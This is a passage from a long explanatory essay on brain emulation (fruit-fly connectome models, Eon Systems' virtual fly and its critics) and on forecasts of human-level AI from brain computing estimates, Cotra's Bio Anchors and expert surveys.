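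The model's mistakes also suggest what it is missing. Real neurons often fire without any input, but in the model they stay silent until something activates them. A neuron called Phantom probably promotes feeding by silencing another neuron that would otherwise block feeding. In the model, that other neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect. The model also got a neuron called Usnea wrong, which seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

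### Adding vision

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network of 64 types of neuron from the part of the visual system that detects motion, and connected them as the connectome specifies. The connectome doesn't include everything that determines how these neurons behave, so they trained the network on a visual task to find the missing values. They then compared the network with recordings from real flies and found that it predicted neural activity across the motion system.

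This is a promising way to fill in what a scan leaves out, but it requires knowing what a circuit is for. Motion detection is a clear enough task to train on. Identifying the task would be much harder for a region of human cortex that contributes to many activities.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In its video, a virtual fly follows a trail of taste cues towards banana slices, stops to clean off imaginary dust, walks on and starts to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, well ahead of even Schons's optimistic estimate.

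A few days later the company explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026). Suppose that the fly's leg touches sugar:

1. The program activates the sugar-sensing neurons in Shiu and colleagues' brain model.
2. It calculates how the brain responds over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. It reads the activity of a few output neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. Two of these, DNa01 and DNa02, control turning, and one called oDN1 controls forward speed. MN9 controls feeding.
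4. Separate programs called controllers convert these signals into movements of the joints. The program simulates the body for 15 milliseconds, works out what the fly now senses, and starts again.

The loop therefore runs about 67 times for each second of the fly's life, which Eon says may be too slow for some behaviours. Its parts have quite different origins:

| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Wiring of the central brain | Connectome, with inferred transmitters |
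| Visual system | Connectome, plus training on a task |
| Choice of input and output neurons | Earlier experiments on flies |
| How strongly the senses drive the brain, and the brain drives the body | Set by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Shape of the body and its 87 joints | X-ray scan of a fly |

More than a thousand descending neurons connect a real fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinates the legs. Eon's fly uses a handful of these neurons and has no nerve cord. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to study how the brain directs the body, but it means the fly's realistic steps are no evidence that the brain model is accurate.

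The visual system contributes even less. Eon calls its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The neurons that light up in the video belong to this visual model, according to *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a critique by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation.

Reports also differ on how many neurons Eon copied. The launch claim was "over 125,000", while Eon's later explanation gives about 140,000. The first figure fits Shiu and colleagues' model, which has 127,400 neurons, and the second matches the size of the fuller map of the fly brain that other researchers published in 2024. Shiu and colleagues probably used an earlier version of the map, from before researchers had finished adding neurons. The difference matters little to Eon's claim, because neither number measures how well the copied neurons work.

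### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington answered Eon with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's brain to a virtual fly. They sent signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, matched at random. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. They used reinforcement learning to train only this network to imitate recordings of real flies walking, and left the worm's wiring unchanged.

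The result walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly's legs have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total. The trained network had learned to produce a fly's walk from whatever signals it received. Brunton and colleagues concluded that a model can behave like an animal without being biologically accurate.

The experiment shows that nobody should judge a copied brain by its behaviour if a trained program sits between the brain and the body, but the worm's brain may still have contributed something. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but they didn't test this. In the reviews that the journal eLife published with the paper, one reviewer asked them to try a random network, a shuffled connectome and a simpler source of signals. Others pointed out that wriggling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's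 wiring might have helped. They suspected that a worm's brain would do worse at a task such as finding its way by sight.

The same controls would help show how much Eon's brain model contributes. Srinivas Turaga, one of the scientists behind the visual model, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. The article says Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's own account mentions only imitation learning and connections set by hand. Eon hadn't released the code that joins the brain to the body when The Decoder reported on the launch, so it was hard for anyone else to check.

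Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He also said that the company had partly wanted to show that such work was exciting and no longer science fiction. In its explanation, Eon also says that the results don't prove that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

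The evidence is better for the fly's eating than for its walking, because Shiu and colleagues had already shown that sugar stops activating MN9 when the connections are shuffled. But they tested the brain model by itself. Carboncopies notes that Eon's virtual world gives the fly only one sensible thing to do at a time, so even a poor brain model might seem to make good decisions. The organization wants emulations judged by whether their internal activity matches a living brain's, including when the animal isn't performing a task.

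### Flies with the wrong wiring

Two other groups compared the fly's wiring with scrambled versions in 2026. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the whole brain's connectome as the layout of a trainable network. They kept the wiring fixed but trained other properties of the neurons, along with the programs that connected them to a virtual body. They then gave the same training to a network with the connections rewired so that each neuron kept the same number of them, to a completely random network, and to an ordinary neural network. The table shows how far each one's body angle was from the target, on average:

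| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Sharp turn at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Real fly wiring | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Rewired | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary neural network | 6.8° | 13.9° |

The real wiring was the most accurate in both tests and learned faster. But the rewired fly also walked fairly well, so a video of walking would have been poor evidence that the wiring mattered. Comparing the wirings is a better way to measure what the real one adds.

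This advantage doesn't make the network an accurate copy of a fly's brain. Jin and colleagues treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, while other models of the fly's brain treat it as inhibitory. If they were wrong, many of the network's connections had the opposite effect from the real ones, yet training still produced walking.

In the September 2026 preprint *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training nothing. They modelled the leg circuits in the nerve cords of two male flies, with about 10,000 neurons each, and fixed the strength of every connection according to its number of synapses. They activated two descending neurons that normally start a fly walking and recorded the motor neurons. For each fly, they compared the real wiring with 30 rewired networks, some of which kept much of its large-scale structure.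 They used the same search to choose three overall settings for every network, so this step didn't favour the real wiring.

Walking requires rhythm, but it also requires opposing muscles to take turns, since a leg can't bend and straighten at once. Guan and colleagues scored this as:

S = average of −correlation(extensor, flexor)

The average covers 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups, and a pair scores zero if either group is barely active. Perfect alternation in every pair would give a score of 1, and perfectly simultaneous activity would give −1.

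Rhythm was easy to produce. In the first fly, 9 of the 30 rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the real one, and in the second fly 14 were. But none was as well coordinated. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17 for coordination, while the best rewired ones scored 0.14 and 0.08. In the real wiring, many neurons excite one muscle group and inhibit the opposing group through another neuron. When Guan and colleagues moved connections from one muscle group to the opposing one, while hardly changing the total input to each motor neuron, the opposing muscles began to contract together.

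This is the best evidence so far that a connectome contains specific instructions for behaviour that a modeller can recover without training. It also supports the reviewers' suspicion about the sphinx, because rhythm is something a wrong brain can produce. But the model has no body or sensory feedback, and the second fly's results were weaker and missed some of the targets Guan and colleagues set in advance. The conclusion also depends on glutamate being inhibitory. In earlier, shorter simulations, making it excitatory removed the real wiring's advantage over some of the rewired networks.

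The obvious next step is to connect a brain, a nerve cord and a body through the fly's own neurons. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes a map, published in Nature in June 2026, that adds the connections between the fly's neurons and its body. A team could use it to replace some of Eon's hand-set links and trained controllers with real wiring. If the simulated fly still walked, and one with shuffled wiring didn't, that would be much stronger evidence of a working copy than Eon's video.

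### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The most famous attempts to simulate a brain began with mammals. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2009 he told an audience that a human brain could be simulated within ten years. In 2015 his team published a model of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a rat's cortex. The simulated neurons were far more detailed than those in Shiu's fly model, but the team had no connectome for them, so it measured a small sample of connections and used rules to fill in the rest.

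Markram also led the early stages of the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. Its best-known goal was to simulate a human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and its management. The project then changed its leadership and moved away from simulating a human brain. When it ended in 2023, it had produced detailed brain atlases, brain-inspired computers and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, but it had not simulated a human brain.

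One of the sphinx paper's reviewers called Blue Brain a "failed" mega-project and cited it as a warning that adding biological detail may produce neither understanding nor a working simulation. The criticism is fair if the project is judged by Markram's promise of a human brain, but it undervalues the data and software that other researchers still use. Markram's ten-year forecast was far too optimistic, since even the rat model lacked a measured wiring diagram and a human brain has more than two million times as many neurons as that model.

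## Forecasts from the brain's computing power

The existence argument doesn't give a date, so some forecasters have tried to estimate one by treating the brain as a computer. They estimate how many operations the brain performs per second, extend the trend in computer prices, and find the year when a machine that fast becomes affordable. Strong AI should arrive around then if the software is ready.

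### Moravec and the retina

Moravec began making such estimates in the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's computer was far too slow for even simple robot vision. His best-known estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand fairly well what it does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

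1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, so it needs 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, which would take a computer 10⁹ instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

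The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec tested the result against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at about a thirtieth of the speed he had estimated for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply to chess, so the test doesn't add much support for the estimate.

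To estimate a date, Moravec assumed that humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* uses the example of Apple's iBook, which in 1999 cost $1,600 and ran about 500 million instructions per second. That is roughly 300 million per second for $1,000, about 18 doublings short of 10¹⁴. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, 18 doublings from 1999 would end in 2035, 2026 and 2017 respectively. Moravec expected the hardware in the 2020s.

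He had expected it much earlier. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed his successive forecasts:

| When he made it | Operations per second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of the Apollo programme | mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

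His estimate of the brain's power rose a hundredfold, but that accounts for only 7 to 13 years of the delay. Most of the rest arose because he gave up hope that anyone would pay for a large machine. By 2004 several supercomputers exceeded his 1980s estimate of the brain's power, but their owners didn't use them for robotics.

In 1999, Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020, ten years before his date for human-level AI.

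### Carlsmith's four methods

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a much more careful estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since become Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform tasks as well as it does.
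- The functional method, which Moravec used, starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate and scales up.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper bound.
- The communication method uses the rate at which information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and did not vet its estimates.

The usual mechanistic calculation assumes that most of the work happens when a spike reaches a synapse:

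synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse = FLOP/s

Low values for all three quantities give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s. High values give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. With 430 trillion synapses, a spike every two seconds and 5 FLOP per spike, the estimate is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Kurzweil's figure is higher mainly because he assumed 200 calculations per second at every connection. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the average neuron fires far less often.

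The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each FLOP needed to match the brain corresponds to at least one erased bit, then matching the brain requires at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't consider the method conclusive, because of assumptions like that one, but he found related arguments persuasive.

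He gave the functional method less weight. He considered estimates based on the visual cortex weak evidence that the mechanistic range wasn't much too low. Some newer models of the retina, built from deep neural networks, pointed to higher numbers, but he considered them even weaker evidence. The higher numbers are still a problem for Moravec's argument, which assumed that scientists understood the retina.

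Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible and concluded that 10¹⁵ was "more likely than not" enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ was necessary. He was estimating how much computing power would be enough, and he stressed that a cleverly designed program might need much less. He also warned that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates.

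In 2020 Nvidia's V100 chip ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost around $10,000, so Moravec's forecasts of hardware prices had been quite good. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain. But nobody had a program that would make Fugaku as capable as a person, so even an accurate figure for the brain's computing power would not have been enough to predict when strong AI would arrive.

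### Why an emulation needs more

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a human-scale emulation would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵. It would also need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so just storing the emulation would take 12,500 to 37,500 of them. The team considers memory, and the speed at which chips can exchange data, more serious obstacles than arithmetic.

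If a brain has 430 trillion synapses, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s allows about 23,000 operations per synapse per second, while Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ allows about two. An emulation has to calculate how each synapse and each part of a neuron changes from moment to moment, and a straightforward program does so even when no spike arrives. Updating synapses only when a spike arrives could cut the computation by perhaps a factor of ten to fifty, which would still leave the emulation well above 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

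A program that only has to match the brain's abilities can leave out much of that detail. To add two prices, a computer simulating a mechanical cash register would have to work out the motion of every gear, while an ordinary program needs one addition. Moravec similarly assumed efficient programs that did the job of a thousand neurons at once. His 10¹⁴ instructions per second comes to about 1,000 for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

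This reduction in computation depends on knowing what the thousand neurons are doing. Emulation doesn't require that knowledge, but it needs more computation as a result. An engineer who understands the brain's task but finds only a poor algorithm for it could also use more computation than the brain does.

### From running to training

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind that is already fully developed. Modern AI systems must also be trained, which takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

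His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used the brain's computing power to estimate the cost of training. Her 2020 draft report, known as "Bio Anchors", forecast when someone could afford to train a transformative model. A model is transformative if many copies of it would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition is based on a model's effects, so it isn't quite the same as strong AI, but a machine with human-level general intelligence would probably meet it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarized Cotra's calculation in 2022.

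Nobody knows how much computation "trained" the human brain, because it isn't obvious what to count. Cotra used six answers, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short | A brain-sized network that learns from lessons of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
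| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | As above, with lessons of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long | As above, with lessons of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

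The lifetime anchor, the simplest, starts from the computation a human brain does in its first 32 years. That is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI under this anchor is ten thousand times higher, at 10²⁸ FLOP. She thought lower figures implausible because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Also, if the low figures were right, AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft, would have used nearly enough computation to train an AI that could transform the world.

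In the neural-network anchors, a "lesson" lasts as long as the system needs to find out whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra called this the effective horizon length. Someone learning to return a tennis serve finds out in a second, while someone learning to choose a career may need decades. Suppose that a brain-sized network uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, and needs 10¹⁴ lessons of about eight hours (3 × 10⁴ seconds) each:

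10¹⁶ × 10¹⁴ × 3 × 10⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

These round numbers were chosen to reproduce the medium anchor. The total would be 10³⁰ if each lesson took one second and 10³⁹ if each took 30 years. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her model.

The genome anchor has far fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The human genome contains about 750 million bytes, but each round of feedback takes years, because an animal has to live with a genome to show whether it works. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode worm. The result is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, which is 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year, or 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

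### Turning FLOP into years

Three trends make a given amount of training more affordable. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

With these trends combined, the effective computation a developer can afford doubles about 1.3 times a year. Suppose that in 2025 a developer could afford the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The medium neural-network anchor is 3 × 10⁷ times higher, or about 25 doublings, so it becomes affordable in 2044. The short anchor becomes affordable around 2038 and the long one around 2050. The long anchor requires 100,000 times as much computation as the short one, but this delays it by only about 13 years.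 Cotra also limited how far prices and algorithms could improve, which delays the higher anchors further.

Since each anchor is uncertain, she spread its weight over a wide range of FLOP around its median. For each year, she calculated how much computation a developer could afford and added up all the weight below that amount. For example, when a developer can afford the medium anchor's median, most of the lifetime, short and genome estimates are affordable too. Those contribute 30%, and half of the medium anchor's weight adds 15%, which brings the total close to one half.

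Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance that training a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. As forecasts of a finished system, she thought the early probabilities were too high, because regulation or other obstacles could cause delays. She thought the late ones were too low, because by then somebody would probably have found a different method.

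### The trend she underestimated

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, had come to think that training with short lessons might be enough, and had seen AI advance faster than she expected. She revised her views again in early 2026, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts about software engineering already seemed "much too conservative" a month later.

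Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with what happened from 2020 to 2025. She was fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year, while she had assumed about 30%. Overall, the computation effectively available for training grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she had expected. In the worked example above, that rate would make the medium anchor affordable in 2032, even with the same estimate of the brain.

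Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly measure progress towards a system nobody has built. This was reasonable at the time, but later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, such as matching the 2012 network.

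Tom Davidson reran the calculation in 2023 with the added possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that 2030 agrees with current opinion, but this agreement doesn't confirm the forecast. The measurements show that one of Cotra's inputs was wrong, but only the arrival of transformative AI could show whether the corrected model is right.

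### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method was a mistake. In 2021 he wrote an imaginary dialogue in which he argues first with Moravec and later with Open Philanthropy. He says the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes with that knowledge. Graphs of computer prices help predict only the first of these, so Moravec could be right about the hardware and still not know when strong AI would arrive.

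An engineered system would use its resources differently from a brain, so the brain's consumption doesn't supply the missing information. Nobody could work out how much fuel an aeroplane will burn from how much a pigeon eats. Yudkowsky was confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that needs fewer operations than a brain. Neurons are slow, noisy and waste energy, and evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. He expected researchers to reach AGI by some method that Cotra's parameters didn't describe, probably before 2050.

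Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied that the model was meant to give a rough latest date for transformative AI, not to identify how it would be built. He argued that if training a huge network would work and becomes affordable by 2050, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by then, in that way or a cheaper one. A new method would make it arrive earlier, which is consistent with the model's latest date. He also wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that if the trends continued, even the training required by the most demanding anchors would probably become affordable this century.

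This is a good answer to the objection that engineers needn't copy the brain's use of resources. But it holds only if the compute-intensive method would work, which Yudkowsky also doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up version of the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design could probably produce transformative AI.

Language models have since improved far more than Yudkowsky suggested they would, which favours Karnofsky on this point. But developers have changed the method as well as the scale, so the evidence doesn't completely settle the matter. Since 2024 they have trained models to reason at length before answering, which uses more computation each time the model runs. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, which sides with Yudkowsky, describes this as exactly the sort of change he had in mind. Astral Codex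 Ten considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. Either way, Yudkowsky was right to expect Cotra's forecast of 2050 to be too late, but the main reason so far is faster progress through the approach she described.

Yudkowsky also made fun of the date. According to "Platt's law", people always predict strong AI about thirty years ahead, and Cotra's 2020 report had chosen 2050. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years away, and that several people he knew had used the same report to support estimates of fifteen years or less. These differences show that the report's method does not automatically produce a thirty-year forecast, but also that the brain comparison leaves the date very uncertain, since informed readers can get fifteen years or forty from it.

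*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to the evolution anchor in particular, because more than 90% of its computation comes from nematodes. The lives of individual worms have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to design a mind, and including them suggests a flaw in how Cotra generated her anchors. Astral Codex Ten replies that removing the strangest anchors would hardly change the result, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. This reply defends the forecast date but gives no reason to believe that the remaining anchors measure the right thing.

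### The anchors and recent models

Developers have now used enough computation to test the lowest anchor. The figures below for GPT-4 and later models are only a rough guide. They are Epoch AI's estimates as given in *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, which took them from a chatbot's summary.

| Model | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10²³ |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
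| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | more than 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁵ |

A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Training Google's language model PaLM took more computation than that, and PaLM didn't transform the world, so a human lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. A brain running at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in the same period, and training GPT-4.5 took more than that as well.

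Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor, 10²⁸ FLOP, is harder to check. She stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so computation used with newer, more efficient algorithms counts for more. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, GPT-4.5's 10²⁶ FLOP was equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020, which is above the anchor. If they improved by only 30% a year, it was equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁶, which is below it. Whether anyone has reached even this lowest anchor therefore depends on how fast algorithms improved. Cotra got that rate wrong, and estimates of it vary about tenfold depending on the task researchers choose.

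The next anchor, 10³², is still thousands of times higher than GPT-4.5's total on the generous estimate. Astral Codex Ten argues that we can already reject it. The anchor assumes that each training lesson lasts seconds to minutes, and in METR's tests, models can complete tasks that take people hours, yet transformative AI hasn't arrived. But METR measures how long a task a finished model can handle, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long each training lesson has to be. A model might learn from short lessons and then carry out long tasks, and Cotra gave this possibility in her 2022 update as a reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

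If training transformative AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP, for example, the higher anchors will have been too high as estimates but still correct as upper limits, which is all Karnofsky claimed for them. A developer could disprove one of these limits only by using that much compute with a suitable training method and still failing to produce transformative AI.

Some forecasters measure progress as Cotra did but no longer base their estimates on the brain. The AI Futures Project still calculates when developers will have enough effective computation for a given milestone, such as an AI that can replace a company's programmers. It estimates how much is enough from the length of the tasks that AI systems can already complete.

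## When experts expect human-level AI

Experts disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Several well-known forecasters expect something close to it in 2027 or 2028, some experts expect it in the 2030s, a survey of 1,580 AI researchers points to 2042, and a panel of experts points to the 2050s. These groups also define human-level AI differently. A machine that writes software without help might exist for years before one that can do every job, so a date is hard to interpret without its definition.

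### Researchers who publish on AI

The 2042 date comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth in a series of surveys that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. It asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The definition, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *AI Impacts Survey*, requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore work that requires being human, such as jury service, and judge whether machines could do the rest, even if nobody has yet adopted them. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, so a machine that could replace only office workers wouldn't count.

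AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

Some respondents say how likely HLMI is by certain years, while others give the years by which it reaches certain probabilities, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts fitted smooth curves to these answers to produce one combined forecast. The date is the year when the combined chance reaches 50%:

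| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

These forecasts don't fit Platt's law well, the joke that people always predict strong AI about thirty years ahead. The predicted wait fell from 45 years to 18, with most of the drop after 2022. The forecasts also span a wide range of dates. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

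The 2042 date might be too late for two reasons. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they predate the models released in 2025 and 2026. Portfolio also reports that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

The survey also asked when machines could take over every occupation, and the answer was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for doing every task better and more cheaply than people. This is odd, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The survey's organisers don't know why the dates are so far apart, though the wording of the questions probably contributes. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the researchers' view should therefore mention 2098 too.

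### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what a standing panel thought between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Its definition of AGI is a commercially available system that:

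- does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025, so it won't rise if people improve. Unlike HLMI, this kind of AGI needn't be able to do physical tasks such as fixing a sink. A footnote to the results instead describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version requires more skill and sets no limit on cost, and it isn't clear which version each panellist had in mind.

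Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80%. The median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It is easy to misread this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The 50% applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance is lower:

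P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. The comparable date in the AI Impacts survey is 2042.

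These overall figures are approximate, because the median of one question and the median of another may come from different people. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cleo put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 100%. Asked about 2050 on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, one of them says 20%, one says 50% and one says 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the true median depends on who gave which answer:

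| Ann | Ben | Cleo | Median overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% × 20% = 10% | 80% × 50% = 40% | 100% × 90% = 90% | 40% |
| 50% × 50% = 25% | 80% × 20% = 16% | 100% × 90% = 90% | 25% |
| 50% × 20% = 10% | 80% × 90% = 72% | 100% × 50% = 50% | 50% |

To get an exact answer, the institute would have to multiply each panellist's own two numbers and then take the median. The shortcut works in the top row because those most confident that AGI will arrive this century also expect it soonest. The same is likely roughly true of the real panel, so 40% is probably close.

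The same experts expect an AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the superforecasters expect it by 2028. So the median expert expects AGI at least twenty years after AI can do a programmer's day of work this reliably. Someone who thinks AGI will quickly follow that milestone should expect it much earlier than the median expert does.

### The AI Futures Project

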